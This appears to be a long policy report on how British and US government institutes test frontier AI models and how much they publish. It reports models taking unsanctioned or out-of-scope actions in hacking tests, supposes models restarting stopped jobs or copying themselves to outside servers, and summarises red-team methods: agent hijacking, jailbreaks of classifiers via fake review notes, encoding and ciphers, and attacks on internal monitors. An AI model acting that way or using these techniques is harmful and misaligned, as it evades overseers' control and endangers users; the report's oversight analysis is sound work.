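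OpenAI's card gives the rate as 12%, while the institute's later report gives it as 29.2%. The reason for the difference is unclear. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so it may have changed the scenario, the counting rule or the version of the model. A customer who read only the card would have seen a rate less than half the later one.

The comparison with older models was the more important addition. OpenAI had said at the top of its card that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The card's section on the institute's tests contains no figures for earlier models, so it didn't cast doubt on that claim. The institute then reported that, in this scenario, Astra went out of scope more often than Sol. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which its monitor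 flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. The two findings can both be true, because ordinary coding puts much less pressure on a model to go out of scope than a hacking challenge it can't solve. A company planning to use Astra for security work would need the institute's result more than OpenAI's.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest cyber range to date, called Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the target. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped the institute build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

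GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

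The institute spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post quotes the institute as writing, "It was solved the first time we used it." The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and also planned to test other companies' models.

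The institute disclosed several limits on the result. The models' safeguards were off. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and the testers had disabled one of the usual Windows defences for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

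This report gave the public more to act on than any of the others. The NCSC published advice alongside it to repair flaws within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An IT department can follow this advice without knowing how the models got in.

The prime minister received the findings before the public did, ahead of a speech on Monday about keeping AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on the market about two weeks before customers could read the findings. The company said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

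### How soon, and about which models

The table lists the institute's main published results on frontier models, including models that were already on the market. A dash means that no firm date is available or that the delay can't be calculated.

| Model | Tested | Released | Published | Delay after release | Named? | Capability or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | April 2024 | Before the tests | 20 May 2024 | – | No, colours only | Chemistry and biology, hacking, agent tasks, jailbreaks |
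| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before release | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days | Yes | Joint evaluation with the US institute |
| o1 | Before release | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days | Yes | Joint evaluation with the US institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before release | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 2 days | Yes | Alignment |
| More than 30 models | Over two years | Various | 18 December 2025 | – | Pooled | Trends in capabilities and safeguards |
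| Claude Mythos Preview | – | No general release | April 2026 | – | Yes | Hacking |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | Spring 2026 | – | Yes | Hacking |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 | – | – | July 2026 | – | Yes | Hacking, compared with closed models |
| Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July 2026 | – | 4 August 2026 | – (7 days after last run) | Yes | Unsanctioned actions on the internet |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days | Yes | Simulated supply-chain attacks |
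| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before release | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 14 days | Yes | Attack on a hardened network |

The institute certainly tested five models with known release dates before they were released. It published its results 2 to 28 days after each release, with a median of about two weeks. Zero Energy also covered GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for 89 days by publication, though the institute may have run that part of the test after the model's release.

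A two-week delay is short by the standards of government science. But on release day, when companies decide whether to connect a new model to their systems, the only account of the institute's tests is usually the one in the developer's system card. OpenAI's card for Astra shows that a developer can describe the tests frankly, but the developer also decides how prominently to feature that description.

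By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries on its list had named only five, in three reports. The number of pre-release tests behind that total does not appear to be public, so the share of those tests that led to a report is unknown. In 2026 the institute named nine more models, in eight reports including Zero Energy. That is a clear improvement, even though three of the nine are open-weight models. Research papers may name others in passing. In the July exercise, the institute ran seven models, but its public summary identifies only two.

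The only closed models that the institute has named in titles or summaries are from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google DeepMind also gives it models before release. The institute may have found nothing remarkable in Google's models, or it may have shared the results only with the company and the government. A customer choosing between Gemini and Claude can't tell which, and may wrongly conclude that the model with no bad publicity is safer.

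### What was new to the public

A report that repeats a system card has some value because it confirms that the developer described the tests fairly, but it gives no new warning. The July incident report did give one, because the runs took place more than six weeks after Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June. The Astra report added a higher rate and an unfavourable comparison to findings that OpenAI had already disclosed.

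Zero Energy is a mixed case. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk and described how the model broke into a browser and an operating system during internal tests. The institute added an independent measurement on a whole company network, with times and costs. It is unclear whether OpenAI's documents for GPT-6.2 Astra had mentioned this result. Outsiders could not match the anonymous results of May 2024 to a system card, so they could not check what the developers had left out.

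All of these reports concern behaviour or capabilities that the institute measured itself. None is known to have published an internal finding that a developer had passed on, such as an incident log or a review of training. The closest is a post of 23 July 2026 about the institute's attacks on frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which watch for misbehaviour while a company's own staff use a model. The post offers "early learnings" about the monitors and their open problems. Testing a monitor can show what it would miss, but outsiders would need the company's logs to learn what it has already caught.

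The institute has itself argued for sharing such material. Writing about the Astra test, it said that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing a model's behaviour, and that its methods could be scaled up considerably. It added that testers also need to spot failures that no earlier model has shown, which it called an urgent and open problem. A developer's logs could help with both, since the company may have seen a failure several weeks before the institute does.

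### What the institute holds back

The institute has good reasons to withhold some details. A full description of a successful attack would help criminals repeat it. Test questions also lose their value once published, because they may end up in developers' training data and later models can then answer from memory. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The institute's 600 chemistry and biology questions would be hard to replace if they leaked.

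Those reasons justify keeping methods and questions secret, but not the names of models. In May 2024 the institute could have said which of the five models gave harmful answers most readily without publishing any jailbreaks. The 2026 reports do roughly that, naming the model and describing its behaviour in general terms. The colour names also hid the identities of products already on sale, so the institute could not have been using them to keep an unreleased model secret.

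Commercial confidentiality is a more plausible reason for leaving names out. Because access is voluntary, a developer that expects bad publicity may stop sending models. It is unclear how much weight the institute gives this. Public criticism of its secrecy has been fairly mild, perhaps because outsiders can't easily object to the omission of results they have never heard about. Kleinman's doubts in 2024 are among the few examples.

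The events of 2026 are a small test of whether the institute loses access when it names models. It named GPT-5.6 Sol in the August incident report and published an unflattering comparison involving GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, a month after the institute attributed 17 unsanctioned actions to the model's predecessor, but the White House's wish to review new models first is a more likely explanation than resentment over a report. The evidence is limited to two companies over a few months, but it suggests that the institute can publish more about named models than it did in its first two years.

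More practically, holding back detail leaves outsiders unable to resolve discrepancies, such as the two attack rates for Astra. In December, the institute also wrote of the two Astra models that "their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared". The context suggests that the institute was inferring abilities it had not measured, but the statement could also refer to results it had measured and kept for the government.

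## The US agreements with five developers

CAISI has published less about American models than the British institute has, and the public knows less about the terms on which it receives them. By May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, but not with Meta, which also builds frontier models.

### How the agreements grew

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The companies and the institute would also jointly study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.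 Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could apparently have stopped sending models without legal consequences.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, their agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear when the two companies renegotiated or which terms changed.

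The stated purpose changed. In 2024 NIST described research on "capabilities and safety risks". In 2026 it wrote about national security and "the state of international AI competition", which does not obviously cover a model that merely hides its edits from engineers.

The companies said little publicly about the new agreements. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Google declined to comment further.

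The May announcement is the fullest official description of the terms. Besides the supply of models with reduced safeguards, mentioned earlier, NIST describes these:

- CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them, assess them again after release and do other research with the developers.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Evaluators from across government may take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.
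- The wording is flexible enough for the parties to respond quickly as AI advances.

Findings can reach other parts of government through the taskforce. If CAISI's testers saw a model design a working attack on a common type of router, for example, the officials who defend federal networks could hear about it from a colleague on the taskforce. Classified testing lets evaluators use secret knowledge of weapons and hacking methods, but it also restricts who can learn the result. CAISI could not publish a classified finding, and a developer's engineers might need security clearances to read it, even if they were best placed to fix the problem.

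NIST also reported a total of more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, without explaining what counts as an evaluation. The total may include tests done after release and tests of the Chinese models that CAISI had evaluated by then, and CAISI may have counted several versions of one model separately. The number of American models that CAISI tested before release could therefore be well below 40.

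### What the public cannot read

NIST described the agreements in two press releases, but their text does not appear to be public. Anyone can request it under US freedom of information law, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer would probably argue that its testing terms qualify. Britain, by contrast, published its memoranda, though they commit the parties to little.

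The most important unknown is whether a developer must tell CAISI what it already knows about its model. NIST says the agreements "support information-sharing" but does not specify who must share what. Suppose a company's engineers catch a new model copying its own files to an outside server in March, and CAISI receives the model in May to test its hacking skills. The company could supply the model, answer every question about the test and never mention the March incident, without breaking any term that NIST has described. CAISI's testers could easily miss the behaviour because they would be focused on hacking.

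It is also unclear how long before release CAISI receives a model, or whether its access extends to models that only the developer's staff use. NIST has not said whether CAISI needs a company's consent to publish a result or pass it to the British institute. NIST says the information-sharing is meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, but it does not list informing the public as a purpose.

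CAISI can act on a finding mostly by advising. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing and that lawmakers had introduced bills to provide it, but none had passed. CAISI has some influence through federal purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems during procurement. An agency could decline to buy a model that tested badly, though the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

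### The joint testing of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that American and British testers had found in their products. These accounts are the best record of what CAISI's access has achieved.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. According to OpenAI, early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and then to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

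CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to CAISI.) The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

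This was an excellent result, but the team broke into the product after release, when customers already had it. CAISI's early access had helped with the preparation. OpenAI does not say whether it checked for earlier attacks that used the same flaws. It concludes that continuing work with outside testers can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release, and the ChatGPT Agent case supports that.

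From May to August 2025, the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and models with certain guardrails removed. It also let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off individual protections, including account bans, so that the testers could attack one part of the system at a time. The two teams met roughly once a week.

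The British testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. In several configurations, malicious content could pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI says the institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. OpenAI does not say how many of the reports it had fully resolved.

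US and UK government testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. They tested models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five lines of attack.

| What the testers did | How Anthropic responded |
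|---|---|
| Added notes falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material, which got past the classifiers entirely | Patched the weakness |
| Encoded harmful exchanges so that standard detection missed them, producing a universal jailbreak | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
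| Split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces within a longer passage | Improved its filters |
| Built a system that automatically refined a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

Anthropic does not say which country's testers found which weakness, or which of the weaknesses were present in a product on sale.

Anthropic also gave the testers internal reports on its safeguards and details of weaknesses it already knew about, which it calls "documented vulnerabilities". This is the clearest known case of a developer passing internal findings to government testers. Anthropic says the material helped the testers pick promising targets instead of "searching blindly". The findings concerned filters around the model, and Anthropic does not mention sharing incident logs from staff use or reviews of training. CyberScoop reported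 that the companies had given the testers access to training data, but neither company's account lists training data.

The public learned of all this mainly from the developers. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent took place in July at the earliest, so OpenAI disclosed it within about ten weeks. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed 13 days later. This three-paragraph note confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the companies' accounts but contains no findings of its own, so a reader who relied on the US government alone would not have known that anyone had broken into ChatGPT Agent.

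### Open about Chinese models

Five days after that note, CAISI showed how much it can publish about a Chinese developer by releasing a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

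Later reports followed the same approach. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model roughly level with American models released two months earlier, but in May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) prints the Chinese developer's claims beside CAISI's comments on them. It also reports that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit.

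CAISI has published nothing comparable on an American model it tested under the current agreements. By June 2026 its news list included only two reports on particular American models, both joint evaluations with Britain from 2024. Most of the 40 evaluations have never led to a public report, even if all the published reports on Chinese models are counted among them. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes how officials made CAISI take down its May announcement and told it in June to stop publishing assessments. Reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July.

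CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives results on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the possible points, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. CAISI ran the three American models with their system-level safeguards off, a configuration that the public versions do not offer. Government access therefore let CAISI publish scores that an ordinary customer could not have produced.

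Those numbers measure how capable the American models are and give little information about how they misbehave. In the Kimi K3 report, CAISI (2026) and the British institute didn't name the American models in the main results. The most capable US models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, but that average doesn't show which American model went furthest.

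One reason for the difference is that the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, while NIST has described no equivalent instruction for American ones. Another is that many Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI needs no permission to test them. But the need for permission cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight and CAISI included it in the DeepSeek comparison only as a reference.

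Politics probably matters too. Lutnick welcomed the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". An official whose superiors want to hear that has little reason to publish an unflattering report on an American company, even if no agreement forbids it.

### Should the results stay private?

The companies' 2025 accounts contain most of the premises of the case for keeping test results confidential, although neither company makes that case explicitly. The first premise is that developers give access voluntarily, so CAISI has to offer terms they will accept.

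Testers also find more when a company gives them material it would never show the public. OpenAI says non-public tools and information helped the British testers find failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to reach. Anthropic's filters improved because the testers could see the scores the filters assigned and adjust their attacks accordingly.

The case then depends on the claim that companies would share less if they expected the results to become public, which is plausible but has weaker evidence. Developers have other reasons to cooperate, including free security work and the hope of avoiding stricter oversight. Tom's Hardware notes that the May agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory reviews. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement even though the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March and two lawsuits were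 still unresolved. OpenAI kept sending models to the British institute after unflattering reports about them.

However, a company could stay in the scheme and keep sending its models, but quietly stop sending its list of known weaknesses. CAISI would then find fewer problems, and nobody outside would know why. No one can tell from the public record whether this has ever happened, so the fact that companies still send models is only modest evidence against the premise.

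Publication can also help attackers, even after a repair, because a jailbreak described in detail might work on a competitor's product long after one company has blocked it. But this risk depends mostly on when a company publishes and how much technical detail it includes. OpenAI and Anthropic described their weaknesses in general terms after fixing most of them, and neither published working instructions.

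If these premises hold, confidentiality keeps some information from the public but helps the government understand the models much better. Developers then repair weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. I think this trade-off is worthwhile for flaws in safeguards. ChatGPT Agent's users benefited more from a repair within one business day than they would have from an early warning, because most of them could have done little about the flaw except stop using the product.

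A tester that must keep its findings confidential cannot warn anyone outside government. Other companies sell agents that browse the web while logged in to their users' accounts, and some of those agents may have had similar flaws in the summer of 2025. Without naming OpenAI, CAISI could have warned all those companies that ordinary software flaws become more dangerous when combined with agent hijacking. OpenAI expects governments to turn such experience into best practices for the whole industry. That guidance helps developers, but customers would still not know which product had failed the test.

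Confidentiality harms the public most, and is harder to defend, when the finding is a warning sign in the model itself. If a model restarts jobs that engineers have stopped, the developer may not know how to train the behaviour out, and no one can patch it in a day. A short public description would alert customers and other developers while giving criminals very little to use. The company also has more to lose from disclosing a problem it can't fix, so it is less likely to do what OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent and tell the public itself.

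The agreements may not bar CAISI from publishing its findings. It published the joint reports in 2024, and its scores for named American models appeared after the renegotiation, so the current terms must permit some publication or the developers must have consented to it. Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping the data confidential. If such methods worked on incident logs, a developer might let CAISI count certain kinds of behaviour without handing over the logs. CAISI would still need permission to publish the count.

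In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a commercial product commonly gives the company a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days, and then publishes whether or not the company has finished. This gives the company time to protect its customers but prevents it from keeping the flaw secret forever. A similar clause in the agreements would let CAISI publish a short description of a serious finding, without the technical details, once the deadline had passed. Nothing in NIST's public descriptions suggests that the agreements contain one.

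## The US halt to public test reports

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that put security agencies in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking capabilities. CAISI has continued testing, but it is not known to have published a report on an American model since.

### Executive Order 14409

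Trump signed the order on 2 June, after officials became alarmed at how well Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws. He had dropped an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before any wider release, while the signed order allows up to 30, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports.

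Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the rules on testing. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model has reached that level. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The order does not mention CAISI, and CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has a consulting role in designing the tests but no named role in the decision.

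The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. Public release may come much later. Because the framework extends to models under development, a developer could use it for a model that only its own staff were using, though the order doesn't require this.

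Government access is subject to appropriate terms on confidentiality, non-disclosure, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require anyone to report results to Congress or the public.

The order provides a channel for findings about software flaws. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of repairs. If a model under test finds a security flaw in a hospital's records system, the clearinghouse could help get it fixed. The order sets up no similar channel for faults in the model's own behaviour.

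Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This applies only to that section, so the government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may also have commercial reasons to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

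### What a cyber benchmark leaves out

The order uses only cyber capability to decide whether a model is covered. A model would not qualify because it could help a novice grow a pathogen or because its filters were easy to bypass. CAISI can still examine such models under its own agreements, but the order doesn't assign anyone to look for these problems. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes giving systems human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from outside attack.

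A test of capability can also miss how a model behaves. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 hacking exercises. One follows its instructions throughout, while the other solves five of its 80 by breaking into a neighbouring server and reading the answers. A benchmark that counts only solutions gives them the same score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent has booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way, unless the evaluator looks at every step. His comments appeared in a November report on CAISI carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación. The NSA's testers may well look at every step, but outsiders can't check because the process is classified.

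The incidents in Anthropic's logs, such as the stopped evaluation jobs, did not require exceptional hacking skill. But models that are good at programming tend to be good at hacking too, so a model that causes trouble inside a company has a fair chance of being covered by the order. Government testers may therefore receive the models that cause these incidents, even though they are looking for something else.

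The testers might learn of other problems by asking developers. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. A developer's own red-teaming results are internal findings, so its answers could alert the government to a problem, but the order does not require companies to answer. The Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, that the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find risks.

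### From a pause to a longer silence

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing while the government implemented the order, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. This implied that the halt would be temporary. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House national security memorandum issued the same month named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

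CAISI had not published a report on a particular American model since 2024, so the halt mainly removed the chance that it would resume. Its assessments of Chinese models continued into July, perhaps because the administration's AI Action Plan calls for them.

CAISI was poorly placed to resist. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving CAISI without a permanent head, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Mullick (2026) reports in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* that Raman was to take over. In November the Associated Press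 found that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST, presumably Raman, was also its acting director.

The order also relied on existing funds, which left CAISI with only its $10 million a year. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, less than the eightfold gap in the Associated Press report, and more than three times its staff. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them.

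Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration forced the company to take it offline, and that the tests had little influence on that decision. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that the companies left out.

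According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said on 4 August that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by their deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way. CBS News reported in September that the administration had not released the framework. The framework's completion was a natural point to let CAISI publish again, but the halt continued. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press, which does not name the members who asked or mention any answer.

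The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, tried to obtain the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined by letter to produce key documents despite the agreement. The public therefore doesn't know whether the government asks developers for their own test results under the framework, or who may disclose a finding afterwards. This is a separate problem from the missing test reports, because the government could publish such general rules without describing any model.

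### The move towards the White House

Cairncross's office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. He may already have had partial control of CAISI when he told it in June to stop publishing. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to co-manage CAISI. Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

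According to the Reuters summary in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have been describing the same arrangement or a looser one that covered more people. Informal reporting is harder for outsiders to oversee because it may leave few records. If a White House adviser phoned a tester to ask for a milder summary, a congressional committee might never find out.

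Trump had meanwhile created another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton would lead it, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Reuters described Clayton's task as coordinating the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The force's authority over CAISI is unclear, and it is not known to have published any test results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment was part of a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy.

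CAISI has since published some guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives a deadline of 22 February. Earlier in the year CAISI had sought comments on a similar draft about automated tests of language models, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Such guidance can help other testers do better work, but it gives the public no information about how any particular model performed.

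On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. According to the Reuters summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to announce a process for ensuring that their models do not access systems in unexpected ways. Such access is much closer to the incidents in the developers' logs than a hacking benchmark is. But the developers will hire the auditors themselves, and the summary mentions neither a role for CAISI nor public reports.

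### State secrets and company secrets

A developer that gives CAISI access to an unreleased model wants its trade secrets kept confidential. A promise of confidentiality protects the developer, and the developer can waive it. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that in 2025 when they published accounts of what government testers had found in their products.

Classification protects the state, and only the government can lift it. Anyone who leaks a classified result may be committing a crime. A developer that receives one can't put it in a system card, even to warn its customers. The order classifies the benchmarking process but leaves open whether the fact that a model is covered would also be secret.

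Suppose NSA testers find that a new model can take over a common type of water-pump controller. The developer wants to warn water companies, but the test is classified, so it has to ask the government first. In a later test, the same model copies itself to a rented server. Government officials want to warn other developers, but they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A single test can fall under both restrictions, and then the public learns the result only if the government and the company both agree.

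In June, officials told CAISI, a civilian agency, to stop issuing reports that it had been free to issue. The instruction does not seem to have been a classification decision or a promise to a company, so officials could reverse it quickly without declassifying anything or renegotiating a contract. The broader shift of testing towards the security agencies would be harder to undo, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI's practice of sharing findings with the public was unlikely to survive that shift.

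Freedom of information law also has separate exemptions for classified national security records and for trade secrets and confidential business information. If a developer consented to disclosure, the government would lose its commercial reason for withholding a test result but could still withhold it as classified. Framework rules that apply to every developer can hardly be one company's trade secret, so the government probably had its own reasons for refusing to release them.

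A disclosure deadline like the one in software security could limit how long a company keeps a finding confidential, but it would not make a classified file public. The usual remedy for state secrecy is to inform people who are cleared to know. The order could have required a report on each covered model to the congressional committees that regularly receive classified briefings. This would have kept the findings secret while giving someone outside the executive branch a chance to notice if one disappeared.

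### Is the secrecy justified?

Publishing the details of a hacking test can help criminals exploit unfixed flaws. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could also use the results to decide which American model is most worth stealing.

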